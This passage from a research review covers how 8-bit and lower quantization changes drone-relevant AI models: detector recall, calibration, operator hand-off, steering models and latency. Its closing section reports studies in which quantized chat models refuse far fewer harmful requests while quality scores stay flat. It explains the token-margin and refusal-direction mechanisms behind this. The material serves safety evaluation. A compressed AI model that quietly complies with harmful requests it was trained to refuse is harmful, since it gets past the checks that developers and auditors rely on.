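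The ship study covers one detector on one chip, and its subjects are ships seen from orbit, not vehicles seen from a drone. Still, Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, found a similar pattern in two of the three road-scene detectors that they quantized to 8 bits:

| Detector | Precision, 32-bit → 8-bit | Recall, 32-bit → 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-S (11 million weights) | 63.3% → 65.3% | 48.0% → 42.1% |
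| YOLOv8-S, distilled from YOLOv8-L | 71.6% → 74.8% | 48.3% → 42.3% |
| YOLOv8-L (44 million weights) | 71.8% → 54.6% | 55.4% → 41.6% |

Like the ship detector, the two small detectors lost recall but not precision. The large one lost both, and nearly half of its detections were false alarms. These figures may come from different confidence thresholds, because YOLOv8's standard evaluation tool picks the threshold that best balances precision and recall for each model.

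Karjol and Hanna attribute the greater losses in large models to the wider spread of their weights, but they did not test this explanation. Among the YOLO12 detectors that Karimov and colleagues quantized, however, the smallest lost the most. Builders therefore can't use a detector's size to predict how much it will lose when quantized.

*CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), about measuring cucumbers with a camera, reports an extreme case in which a quantized detector returned no detections at all. Like some newer detectors, it output box coordinates and confidence scores in one block of numbers, and the quantizer gave the whole block a single scale. If the coordinates run up to 640 pixels, one 8-bit step is about 2.5, so every score between 0 and 1 rounds to zero. Better sample images cannot fix this. The fault is obvious, unlike the bad range calibration that halved the Tartu drone detector's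 score.

### Small objects in aerial images

A vehicle twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels, so drones spend much of their time looking at small objects. Le, Szczepanski and Poreba (2026), in *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers*, quantized three sizes of a detector called LW-DETR and tested them on two collections of images. COCO contains everyday photos, and VisDrone contains aerial scenes with many small, crowded objects. The table shows how much of its average precision each model lost, as a percentage of its score before quantization:

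| Model | COCO, all objects | VisDrone, all objects | VisDrone, small | VisDrone, medium | VisDrone, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 14% | 48% | 65% | 43% | 35% |
| Small | 10% | 23% | 29% | 21% | 14% |
| Medium | 13% | 40% | 52% | 34% | 25% |

The tiny model lost a seventh of its performance on COCO but nearly half on aerial images, so a developer who tested it only on COCO would underestimate the loss on aerial images. Retraining with simulated quantization reduced the loss on small objects to 38% for the tiny model, 14% for the small model and 31% for the medium model.

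Before quantization, the models scored only 7 to 9 points out of 100 on small objects in VisDrone, so a loss of a few points is a large percentage drop. Large objects lost more points. Le and colleagues also ran every operation in whole-number arithmetic, including steps that engineers often leave at higher precision, so a more ordinary 8-bit conversion might do less damage.

Luo, Fogarasi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Training for Efficient Object Detection on FPGAs*, offer an explanation for the extra loss on small objects. A detector turns the image into an internal grid of numbers, and an object covers some of its cells. Rounding errors in different cells partly cancel out when the network combines them, so a large object gives a cleaner signal. For an object that covers $N$ cells at a bit width of $b$, they estimate the ratio of signal to rounding error, in decibels,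 as

$$6.02\,b + 1.76 + 10\log_{10} N$$

An object that covers 4 cells has a signal-to-noise ratio 14 decibels lower than one that covers 100. Each bit of precision adds about 6 decibels, so the difference equals the loss from using about 2.3 fewer bits.

The formula can understate the harm from 8-bit rounding because it assumes that the signal fills the whole quantization range. Under that assumption, it gives about 50 decibels even for a single cell, so the signal is roughly 300 times as strong as the error. If an outlier has stretched the range so that the object's signal fills only a sixteenth of it, four of the eight bits are wasted, and small objects have the smallest margin to absorb that loss. The formula also assumes that the errors in different cells are independent, which clipping errors may not be.

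To remedy this, Luo and colleagues added a training penalty for differences between the full and quantized models' internal numbers, and divided it by the object's area. An object of 100 pixels therefore counts 100 times as much as one of 10,000 pixels. They tested the method on small birds, with airport safety in mind, and on buildings seen from the air. They report minimal loss of accuracy at 8 bits.

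The Tartu team's drone detector also did worse on small people. Jafari and colleagues report that the good 8-bit version found 80% of people 32 to 72 pixels tall, 73% of those 20 to 32 pixels tall, and 59% of those 12 to 20 pixels tall. These figures cover only the quantized model, so they don't show how much of the decline quantization caused, since small people are harder to detect anyway.

If compression reduces recall mainly for small objects, a drone will recognize a vehicle later in its approach. The drone and anyone supervising it then have less time to choose another course.

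### Noise and blur

Poor images hurt every detector, and quantization does not always make matters worse. Karimov and colleagues added artificial noise and blur to COCO photos and tested 32-bit and 8-bit versions of YOLO12. The table gives the percentage of its own clean-image score that each version lost:

| Model size | Light noise, 32-bit / 8-bit | Heavier noise, 32-bit / 8-bit | Blur, 32-bit / 8-bit |
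|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 24.5 / 29.4 | 59.3 / 60.6 | 13.1 / 13.2 |
| Small | 18.5 / 23.6 | 47.1 / 47.7 | 12.4 / 11.5 |
| Medium | 13.3 / 17.2 | 31.6 / 36.1 | 12.3 / 11.0 |
| Large | 12.0 / 18.4 | 29.7 / 30.0 | 11.6 / 11.7 |
| Extra-large | 11.1 / 12.5 | 27.2 / 34.7 | 11.9 / 15.1 |

On blurred images, quantization made almost no difference or helped slightly, except in the largest model. Low contrast and heavy JPEG compression typically reduced performance by less than 2% in every version. Noise degraded the 8-bit versions more at every model size, though often only slightly more.

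Part of that gap comes from measuring the losses as percentages, because the 8-bit versions start from lower scores. For the nano model, light noise alone lowered mean average precision by 9.9 points, and quantization alone lowered it by 7.2. Together they reduced it by 17.0 points, almost exactly the sum. At the other sizes, the combined loss was 0.4 to 2.9 points more than the sum.

For a small drone, the main worry is that the ordinary losses from quantization and image noise add up. The nano model scored 40.5 at full precision on clean photos, the figure a developer might advertise. It scored 23.5 at 8 bits on photos with light noise, which are closer to what a cheap camera might produce at dusk.

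Using noisy and blurred images for range calibration helped only the largest model, whose loss under heavier noise fell from 34.7% to 28.1%. Real drone footage can combine noise, vibration, smoke and compression in ways these tests did not cover.

### What should 80% confidence mean?

In the uses discussed so far, a score only had to pass a threshold. People and software may also read a score as a probability, which requires good *confidence calibration*. When a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

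*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. *Cal-DETR* (2023) gives the version for detectors, which uses precision:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{precision}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

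where $n_b$ is the number of detections in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose two versions of a detector each report 100 objects, in two bins of 50:

| Version | Confidence | Right, of 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 90% | 45 (90%) | 0 |
| Full model | 60% | 30 (60%) | 0 |
| Compressed model | 95% | 40 (80%) | 15 points |
| Compressed model | 60% | 35 (70%) | 10 points |

Both versions get 75 detections right, but the full model's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero and the compressed model's is 12.5 points. Anyone who trusts the compressed model's 95% confidence will expect 2 or 3 errors in that bin and get 10.

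ECE leaves out objects that the detector never reported, such as the extra ships that fell below the threshold. It also doesn't measure whether confidence separates correct detections from wrong ones. A detector that gave each of these 100 objects a confidence of 75% would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would be useless for deciding which detections to check.

### What quantization does to confidence

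In language models, 4-bit quantization usually makes confidence less accurate. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit versions of eight models with the originals on nine sets of questions. Depending on the version, ECE got worse in 58 to 67% of the 72 combinations of model and question set, and accuracy got worse in 76 to 85%.

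Confidence doesn't always change in the same direction either. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found slightly lower average confidence in most 4-bit models, with a 10% drop in one case. Confidence in individual answers can shift more than the average, as in the truck example earlier. According to a summary in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Proskurina and colleagues found in 2024 that confidence dropped most on questions where the full model was already unsure.

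The sample data used during quantization also affects confidence. Yang and colleagues found that a sample with 75% near ties best preserved a model's judgment of whether a question had an answer, while samples with fewer near ties did better on general multiple-choice questions.

Vision models give equally mixed results. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) simulated quantization in CLIP-type models, which classify an image by matching it with short descriptions. With 8-bit weights and activations, ECE improved in nearly 40% of 20,160 test runs. Results depended on the original model's training data and on the quantization method. Quantizing the text-reading part without retraining roughly doubled ECE.

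A simple correction often repairs this kind of damage. Bouguerra and colleagues rescaled all of each quantized model's scores by a single number, and the average ECE of the fully quantized models fell to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the full models. The full models did not get the same correction, so the comparison favors the quantized ones. The correction also worked less well when the team fitted it on noisier data. Yang and colleagues point out that rescaling all the scores does not change which answer ranks first, so it cannot undo a flip.

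Stable accuracy after quantization is not evidence that a model's confidence is trustworthy, and may even be a warning sign of overconfidence. In *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*, Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021) argue that overconfidence can protect a classifier's accuracy. In an overconfident model, the low-confidence answers that rounding tends to change are mostly wrong already, so changing them has little effect on accuracy. A model with more accurate confidence could lose more accuracy when quantized. They tested only a few image classifiers on different datasets, so their evidence supports the argument but doesn't settle it.

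### Can a second copy reveal the errors?

Quantization tends to change uncertain answers, so disagreement between two copies of a model might signal an error. Khan and T tested this idea in *One Model, Two Precisions* (November 2026). An 8-bit copy of a small language model answers a multiple-choice question, and a copy with fewer bits is given the same question. The less probability the second copy assigns to the first copy's answer, the more suspect that answer is.

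They used 8,398 questions and two models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. To grade a warning signal, they took pairs of one wrong and one right answer and measured how often the signal rated the wrong one as more suspicious. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1:

| Warning signal | Extra data read, relative to one 8-bit pass | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
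| The 8-bit copy's own uncertainty | None | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Disagreement after moving the options around | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The second copy added almost no information, because it mostly flagged answers in which the first copy already had low confidence. Copies with fewer bits did worse. A 3-bit version of the smaller model performed close to chance, and by one measure its answers differed most from the 8-bit copy's when the 8-bit copy was confident and correct. Adding random noise to the weights worked about as well as rounding them, so the weak signal was not specific to quantization.

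Asking the same 8-bit copy again with the options reordered was more useful. A detector has no options to reorder, but a similar test would be to mirror or shift the image and check whether the detector still finds the object. Khan and T did not try this or test any vision models.

Results from breast X-rays seem to show the opposite. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (Kotla and Gomez, 2026) compared 32-bit and 8-bit versions of four classifiers that label a growth as malignant or benign. In the quarter of cases where the two versions' outputs differed most, the 8-bit model's accuracy was 21 to 31 percentage points lower than in the rest. The gap was only 15 to 19 points for the quarter with the lowest confidence.

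The two studies are compatible because Khan and T compared the deployed model with a rougher copy, while Kotla and Gomez compared it with a better one. There are also only two possible labels, so when the versions disagree, exactly one of them is right. Where the outputs of the full and 8-bit versions of one classifier, ResNet-50, differed most, the full model was right about 70% of the time and the 8-bit model about 31%. A drone that could run the full model would do better to use the full model's answer than to treat the disagreement as a warning.

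The method is more useful before deployment. A team could run both versions on unlabeled footage and look for the scenes where their outputs differ most, as Kotla and Gomez suggest for hospitals that lack labeled images.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Suppose a drone ignores detections below 0.30, sends those between 0.30 and 0.80 to an operator, and tracks anything above 0.80 without review. If compression lowers every score by a third, a detection at 0.90 drops to 0.60 and gives the operator more work. One at 0.42 drops to 0.28, and the operator never sees it. If compression raises the scores instead, the drone tracks some objects that the operator should have checked first.

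A team can reset both limits for the compressed model, but it may then have to send more cases to the operator. Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*, measured this for models that answer questions about pictures. They calculated how many questions a model could answer alone, starting with those it was most confident about, before errors exceeded a fixed share of its answers. For Idefics3, which has 8 billion weights, they quantized the weights with two methods, HQQ and MBQ:

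| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Answered alone, 1% error limit | Answered alone, 5% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 79.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| 8-bit (MBQ) | 79.3% | 5.1% | 23.9% | 53.3% |
| 4-bit (MBQ) | 78.1% | 5.2% | 18.0% | 49.3% |
| 4-bit (HQQ) | 77.2% | 6.1% | 16.3% | 48.3% |
| 3-bit (MBQ) | 71.2% | 3.9% | 7.2% | 33.5% |
| 3-bit (HQQ) | 64.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

At 8 bits, nothing important changed. At 4 bits with MBQ, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, but the share of questions the model could answer alone under the strict limit fell by about a quarter. The 3-bit MBQ version has the best ECE in the table, yet it could answer less than a third as many questions under that limit as the full-precision model. A second model, Qwen2-VL, lost much less. Under the strict limit, its 4-bit MBQ version could answer 41.1% of questions, compared with 42.6% at full precision.

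These figures are a best case because they assume someone set the cut-off using labeled data of the same kind. If the team kept the full model's cut-off, the error rate might rise unnoticed while the operator's workload hardly changed.

Kurz and colleagues recovered much of the loss with a small extra network that estimates whether an answer is right. With this network, the 4-bit MBQ version of Idefics3 could answer 32.9% of questions under the 1% limit. The full model could answer fewer than that using its own confidence, but 36.3% using the extra network. On very unfamiliar questions and poor images, where a drone crew would most need it, the extra network delayed the collapse in reliability but did not prevent it.

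Some errors would never reach the operator at any sensible cut-off. In Khan and T's tests, the smaller model got 29.5% of answers wrong even in the third of questions where its uncertainty was lowest. That model was right only half the time overall, so a good detector should do far better, but confident mistakes are a problem for any system that relies on a model to flag its own uncertain answers.

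The operator won't see objects that the detector misses unless the drone sends more than the detections. Goudemant and colleagues tested two ways of sending satellite pictures to the ground at the lower threshold of 0.10. Sending only a small crop around each detected ship lost 17% of the ships, while sending the whole square tile around any detection lost only 2%, because most of the missed ships were near one that the detector found. The tiles took about ten times as much data, which may be more than a drone's link can carry. They would also help much less on the open sea, where a missed ship usually has no others nearby, or with a single vehicle on an empty road.

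## What happens when a compressed model steers or plans?

A model that steers a drone affects what the camera shows next, unlike a detector, which only labels the images it receives. One changed output from the steering model can therefore change every image after it.

### From image to movement

Most models that steer from pictures and written instructions share their first stages. A *vision encoder* turns the camera image into numbers, and a small *projector* converts these into input for a language model, which combines it with the instruction. The models differ in how they produce a movement. StreamVLN, the indoor navigation model that Jonna and colleagues compressed for their EdgeVLN system, picks its next four actions, each of which can be move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. A *vision-language-action model* has an *action head*, often a smaller network, that outputs motor commands.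 The action head of π0.5, a robot-arm model with 3.4 billion weights, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into the arm's next ten movements.

On a drone, the model may choose only where to go. In *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) flew small drones with a quantized model on a Jetson Orin NX. Twice a second the model gave a waypoint and a heading, and conventional planning software turned these into a flight path around obstacles, updating it more than 200 times a second. The drones completed 91 of 101 real-world tasks, and none of the failures was a collision. With this design, if quantization changes the model's answer, it can send the drone to the wrong place but is unlikely to crash it. For an armed drone, going to the wrong place may be more dangerous than crashing.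 Wu and colleagues did not fly the drones with the unquantized model for comparison, so the results don't show what quantization changed.

### Why recorded images are not enough

Suppose compression makes a drone turn 3 degrees too far. After 50 metres it is 2.6 metres off course, and its camera view differs from the one the full model would have had. The compressed model may use the new view to steer back, or the target may be out of frame, causing more mistakes. An *open-loop* test cannot show which will happen because it uses recorded images, so the next image is the same whatever the model does. A *closed-loop* test carries out each action and takes the next image from the new position.

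In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) ran more than 180,000 closed-loop episodes with four vision-language-action models. Several 4-bit and 8-bit versions of π0.5 had action errors ranging from 0.2% to 3.6% on recorded frames, yet succeeded about equally often. The version with the 3.6% error failed only when the team ran it with a different arithmetic routine. On one frame, a number inside the network exceeded the largest value the 16-bit format can hold, and the program crashed, though the average error had shown no sign of the problem.

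Even during a closed-loop run, the size of a compressed model's errors doesn't reliably predict whether the model will succeed. *ActQuant* (2026) compares two versions of one robot-arm model, both at 2.5 bits per weight. At every point in their runs, the researchers compared each version's action with the one the 16-bit model would have taken. Late in the runs, the two versions' typical deviations differed by only about 12%, but one version completed 38 of 50 tasks and the other 6.

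### Navigation at 4 bits

Jonna and colleagues tested each version of StreamVLN on 1,839 routes through simulated buildings. A run counted as a success if the model stopped close enough to the goal:

| Version | Success | Passed close enough at some point | Time per step on the Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 57.69% | 65.04% | 13.98 s |
| 8-bit | 57.04% | 64.82% | Ran out of memory after 8 steps |
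| 4-bit (IQ4_NL) | 57.31% | 64.11% | 0.67 s |
| 2-bit | 46.00% | 55.79% | 21.81 s |

The 4-bit version completed seven fewer routes than the full model. Both versions passed the goal without stopping about equally often, so quantization did not cause that fault. Many more than seven routes could have changed outcome, because new successes offset new failures in the net count. For example, when the team added a small network to check the decision to stop, success rose by 13 routes because the check fixed 26 and caused 13 others to fail.

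This is good evidence that 4-bit weights can preserve navigation, at least when the vision encoder stays at 16 bits, as it did here. However, the team didn't measure success on the Jetson. They ran every version's routes on the same graphics card, because identical models take different paths on different chips once small differences affect the next image. They timed the Jetson separately by feeding it 89 recorded frames while the robot stood still.

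### Which parts tolerate low precision?

The answer varies so much between models that no general rule has survived testing. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VLAQuantBench*, quantized four robot-arm models by plain rounding and tested them on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. These are the success rates on one group of ten tasks:

| Model | Full | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights and activations |
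|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 78.0% | 77.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% | 61.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 36.0% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 96.8% | 97.4% | 95.8% | 96.3% | 0% |

Quantizing only the weights to 8 bits was safe for all four. Quantizing the activations as well ruined OpenVLA-OFT because of a single layer, the last in its action head, which outputs the arm's movements. That layer has 28,672 weights, or about one in 260,000 of those quantized. When Xu and colleagues quantized everything except that layer to 8 bits, the success rate returned to 99%. They suggest that errors in this layer do more harm because they pass directly into the arm's movements.

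Quantizing π0.5's last layer to 4 bits lowered its success rate by only 2 points, so not every vision-language-action model needs that layer protected. The effect of quantizing other parts also varies by model. With 4-bit weights and activations in the language model alone, π0.5 never succeeded, while X-VLA still succeeded 96.3% of the time. When only the action head was quantized this way, π0.5 succeeded 70.5% of the time and X-VLA never did.

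Testing parts of a model one at a time can also be misleading. In π0.5's action head, quantizing one group of layers lowered success by 1 point and quantizing another lowered it by 5.5, but quantizing both lowered it by 97.5. Quantizing 18 more layers left success at 7%, and quantizing the remaining 41 as well raised it to 70.5%, perhaps because some of the errors cancelled out. This interaction between the two groups almost vanished once the team used two recorded episodes to smooth and clip the activations. The same procedure cut π0's overall success from 61% to 10.5%.

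A better quantization method can make 4-bit activations usable. *FoldQuantVLA* (2026) reports 97.1% success for π0.5 with 4-bit weights and activations, compared with 98.0% for the 16-bit version on the same software. Xu and colleagues got 0% success with plain rounding at the same nominal bit width.

The effect of a quantization error depends partly on when it occurs. According to *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an action head that refines random numbers over several rounds tolerates more quantization in the early rounds, because later rounds shrink the error, while errors in the last round go uncorrected. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) found that quantizing π0.5 to 2 bits shifted an internal signal in the action head by nearly the same amount each time the model ran. A constant error like this could keep pushing a drone the same way, whereas random errors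 may cancel out over a flight.

The evidence for small vision-language models on Jetson computers comes from questions about still images. *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) quantized one part at a time in five models. Quantizing the language model to 4 bits lowered the total score of LLaVA-OV-0.5B, the smallest model, by 16% on an Orin NX, while Qwen3-VL-2B's score rose by 3%. LLaVA's total combined a 20% loss in perception with a 15% gain on reasoning questions, and for a drone the loss matters more than the gain. Quantizing the vision encoders to 8 bits changed the total scores by less than 3%. These tests cannot show how either change would affect a flight.

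### Losses that appear in unfamiliar scenes

The full models already succeed on nearly all of LIBERO's ordinary tasks, which leaves few close calls for quantization to change. Bukhari and colleagues therefore also used a harder version that alters the camera angle, lighting, wording of the instruction and other conditions. They gave the full and quantized models exactly the same altered tasks. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points:

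| Model | Quantization | Ordinary tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 4-bit, plain rounding | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5 | 4-bit, ActQuant | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5 | 3-bit, ActQuant | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4-bit, ActQuant | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations, QuantVLA | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA | 4-bit, AWQ | −0.7 | −4.3 |

ActQuant and QuantVLA, two methods designed for robot models, did worse than plain rounding at 4 bits. QuantVLA appeared harmless on ordinary tasks, but on the most heavily altered ones, GR00T's success rate fell from 56.2% to 43.8%. Bukhari and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar scene can make a decision close enough for a small error to change it. This is consistent with the link between narrow margins and changed decisions in other models.

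Tests on real robots can also show losses that don't appear in simulation. Xu and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 to pick up and place objects with a real arm, and ran 50 trials of each version on each task. The 8-bit versions scored within 6 points of the full models. Reducing the activations to 8 bits in the 4-bit versions lowered scores by a further 18 to 40 points, although the same change had not lowered π0.5's score in simulation. The real and simulated tests used differently trained models, so training may explain part of the gap.

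A robot arm can pause and try again, but a drone closing on a target may not be able to. No public study seems to compare full and quantized versions of a steering model on a military drone.

### What does choosing a smaller model cost?

A builder who cannot fit a large model on a drone can also switch to a small one. Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation*, tested this choice on a simulated quadcopter. Conventional software flew the drone, followed painted lines and read direction signs in the form of QR codes. A vision-language model acted as a copilot, giving advice in a fixed format, and the software discarded any reply that broke the format. For the degraded scenes, the team corrupted half the QR codes. Each pair of figures gives the normal scenes first and the degraded ones second:

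| Copilot | Average time per reply | Correctly formatted replies | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% / 0% |
| Moondream, 1.8 billion weights | 0.7 s / 0.7 s | 14.5% / 1.4% | 0% / 16.7% |
| LLaVA-Llama3, 8 billion | 2.7 s / 3.1 s | 99.5% / 99.2% | 80% / 33.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | 5.6 s / 5.6 s | 100% / 100% | 100% / 78.6% |

In degraded scenes, the software had to discard nearly all of Moondream's output. The largest model followed the format every time and completed most missions, despite taking eight times as long to answer. Correct format was not enough for the 8-billion-weight model, which completed only a third of the missions in degraded scenes.

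The three models were trained differently, so the results show the drawbacks of choosing a smaller model, not the effect of quantization. Sodre and colleagues leave quantization to future work. A 4-bit version of the 11-billion-weight model might or might not follow the format just as well. There were also few trials, with a minimum of five per copilot in each setting.

### Is the slower model safer?

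A late answer can be as harmful as a wrong one. In a second study, Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models*, estimate the longest delay a drone can tolerate by dividing the distance it can safely stray, $e_{\max}$, by its speed, $v$:

$$t_{\max} = \frac{e_{\max}}{v} = \frac{2.5 \text{ m}}{0.5 \text{ m/s}} = 5 \text{ s}$$

At 20 metres per second, the same 2.5 metres would allow only 0.125 seconds. This limit is approximate. In the first study, the largest model averaged 5.6 seconds per reply but still completed every normal mission, because the drone slowed down while waiting and could fly back to where it had taken the picture.

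These measures no longer helped far beyond the limit. On a laptop whose graphics chip had 6 GB of memory, the 11-billion-weight model took 31.4 seconds per reply and completed 31.2% of missions, compared with 3.3 seconds and 100% on a desktop. Moondream took 2.4 seconds on the laptop and completed 80%. It may have contributed little to that result, since over 80% of its replies still broke the format and the conventional software could complete normal missions alone. That might also explain why Moondream scored 95% on the desktop in the second study but 0% in the first.

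Quantization can shorten a model's delay enough to make it usable. The full StreamVLN does not fit in the Jetson's memory, so the computer keeps reading part of it from storage. Each four-action decision takes about 52 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the 4-bit version. With 2.5 metres to spare, the formula allows a speed of 1 metre per second with the 4-bit version and 5 centimetres per second with the full one. The full model had a slightly higher success rate in the simulator, but the simulator waited for each action, so the delay did not affect the result. On a moving robot, the delay would outweigh that advantage.

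In *LiteVLA-Edge*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that fast replies let a robot correct itself in mid-movement instead of stopping to compute. Their 4-bit model, with 256 million weights, answers in 0.15 seconds on a Jetson Orin. They measured only timing, and did not test whether the robot completed any task or compare the model with its uncompressed version. They cite the steady timing as a sign of stable control, but steady timing does not show that the model's commands are correct.

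Quantization may not speed up a model that already fits on the device. Bukhari and colleagues found that 4-bit versions of their robot models ran up to 14% faster on one data-centre chip but up to 1.9 times slower on a Jetson AGX Thor. π0.5 spends much of its time in the action head, which they had left at 16 bits. The quantized layers process the whole image and instruction in one pass, so the chip spends its time on arithmetic rather than on reading weights, and converting the 4-bit weights back to higher precision adds work. Shin, Kim and colleagues found that 8-bit vision encoders took up to 4.7 times as long on Jetsons. However, *FoldQuantVLA* reports that 4-bit weights and activations, run with software built for them, gave a further speed-up of 1.20 to 1.33 times on an Orin.

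Even a faster model can take longer to finish the job. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DyQ-VLA*, ran π0.5 at full precision and with ActQuant at 4 bits. Success was almost the same, at 97.0% and 96.5%, but successful runs took an average of 159.7 steps with the full model and 191.2 with the quantized one, which needed more corrections. Each step was 1.10 times as fast, so over the whole task the speed-up was

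$$1.10 \times \frac{159.7}{191.2} \approx 0.92$$

which means the quantized model spent longer computing overall. On a drone, 20% more steps could also mean a longer flight and a flatter battery. Zheng and colleagues' own method varies the precision of the activations during the task and corrects for accumulated errors in rotation. It needed only 149.5 steps and cut total computing time almost in half. On a real arm it succeeded in 44 of 60 trials, against 45 for the full model and 38 to 43 for four other quantized versions.

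Their comparison with other methods needs caution because they report 11.5% success for π0.5 with 4-bit AWQ, while Bukhari and colleagues report 97.0% for the same model, method, bit width and tasks. The two teams probably quantized different layers.

A builder who needs speed more than memory can compile the model without quantizing it. Bukhari and colleagues made the unquantized π0.5 run 3.8 times as fast on a data-centre chip by compiling alone, a larger speedup than any quantization method gave them.

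## Do refusals and other trained limits survive compression?

A planning model can complete its mission and still do something its developers trained it not to do. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, follow instructions and constraints, and avoid stereotypes. Tests of accuracy or mission success cover little of this behavior.

### Why refusal might be fragile

The first words of a chat model's reply shape the rest. A reply that opens with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse, while one that opens with "Here is" usually goes on to help. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites earlier research showing that refusal is concentrated in these first few tokens. Refusal also depends on a single *direction* in the activations, a weighted sum of the thousands of numbers in the model's internal state. When that sum is high,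 the model tends to refuse.

Both findings suggest that a small error in the wrong place could change the outcome. If "I" (as in "I can't") is only slightly more likely than "Here" to start the response, rounding can reverse their order, and the model will help instead of refusing. The same errors could turn help into a refusal on another request, so a narrow margin explains why individual decisions change, but not why a model would refuse less overall.

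GPTQ and AWQ quantize a model using sample text, which engineers choose to preserve the model's abilities. Neither method checks what the model refuses. Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that this text carries no information about avoiding bias. If it contains no harmful requests, it also carries little information about refusing them.

### How many refusals do quantized models lose?

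Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 quantized variants and found no method that was consistently the safest. Two of their models show how the ranking can reverse. The team put 1,067 questions to each version, chosen because a chat model would probably decline them on ethical grounds. Another model judged whether the answers were safe, and agreed with human experts 92% of the time. The table gives the share of safe answers:

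| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit (QUIK) | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit (QUIP#) | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2-bit (AQLM) | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| 2-bit (QUIP#) | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Bit width did not reliably predict safety either, since Llama's 2-bit AQLM version gave more safe answers than its 4-bit QUIP# version.

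Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether developers can skip safety tests when a quantized model's answers are still good. The study compared 51 versions of six models, none larger than about 7 billion weights. Kadadekar measured quality by how closely the answers matched reference texts, and safety partly by how often the model refused harmful requests. A version counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusals fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition, including seven of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ:

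| Model | Method | Change in quality, points | Change in refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

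In the three worst cases the quality score went up, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved them. The largest change in refusals fell from 68 points to 57 when a judge model scored them. The list of hidden dangers stayed the same after a second judge model relabeled 11,470 answers, but no person checked the labels. In the six versions that used Q4_K_M, another nominally 4-bit format, the judge found no change in refusals larger than 3 points.

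Prasad and Pal reached a more reassuring conclusion the same month in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (2026). They compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of nine models and measured how often harmful prompts succeeded. Quantizing to 4 bits with AWQ left the success rate unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine. The clearest damage was in SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

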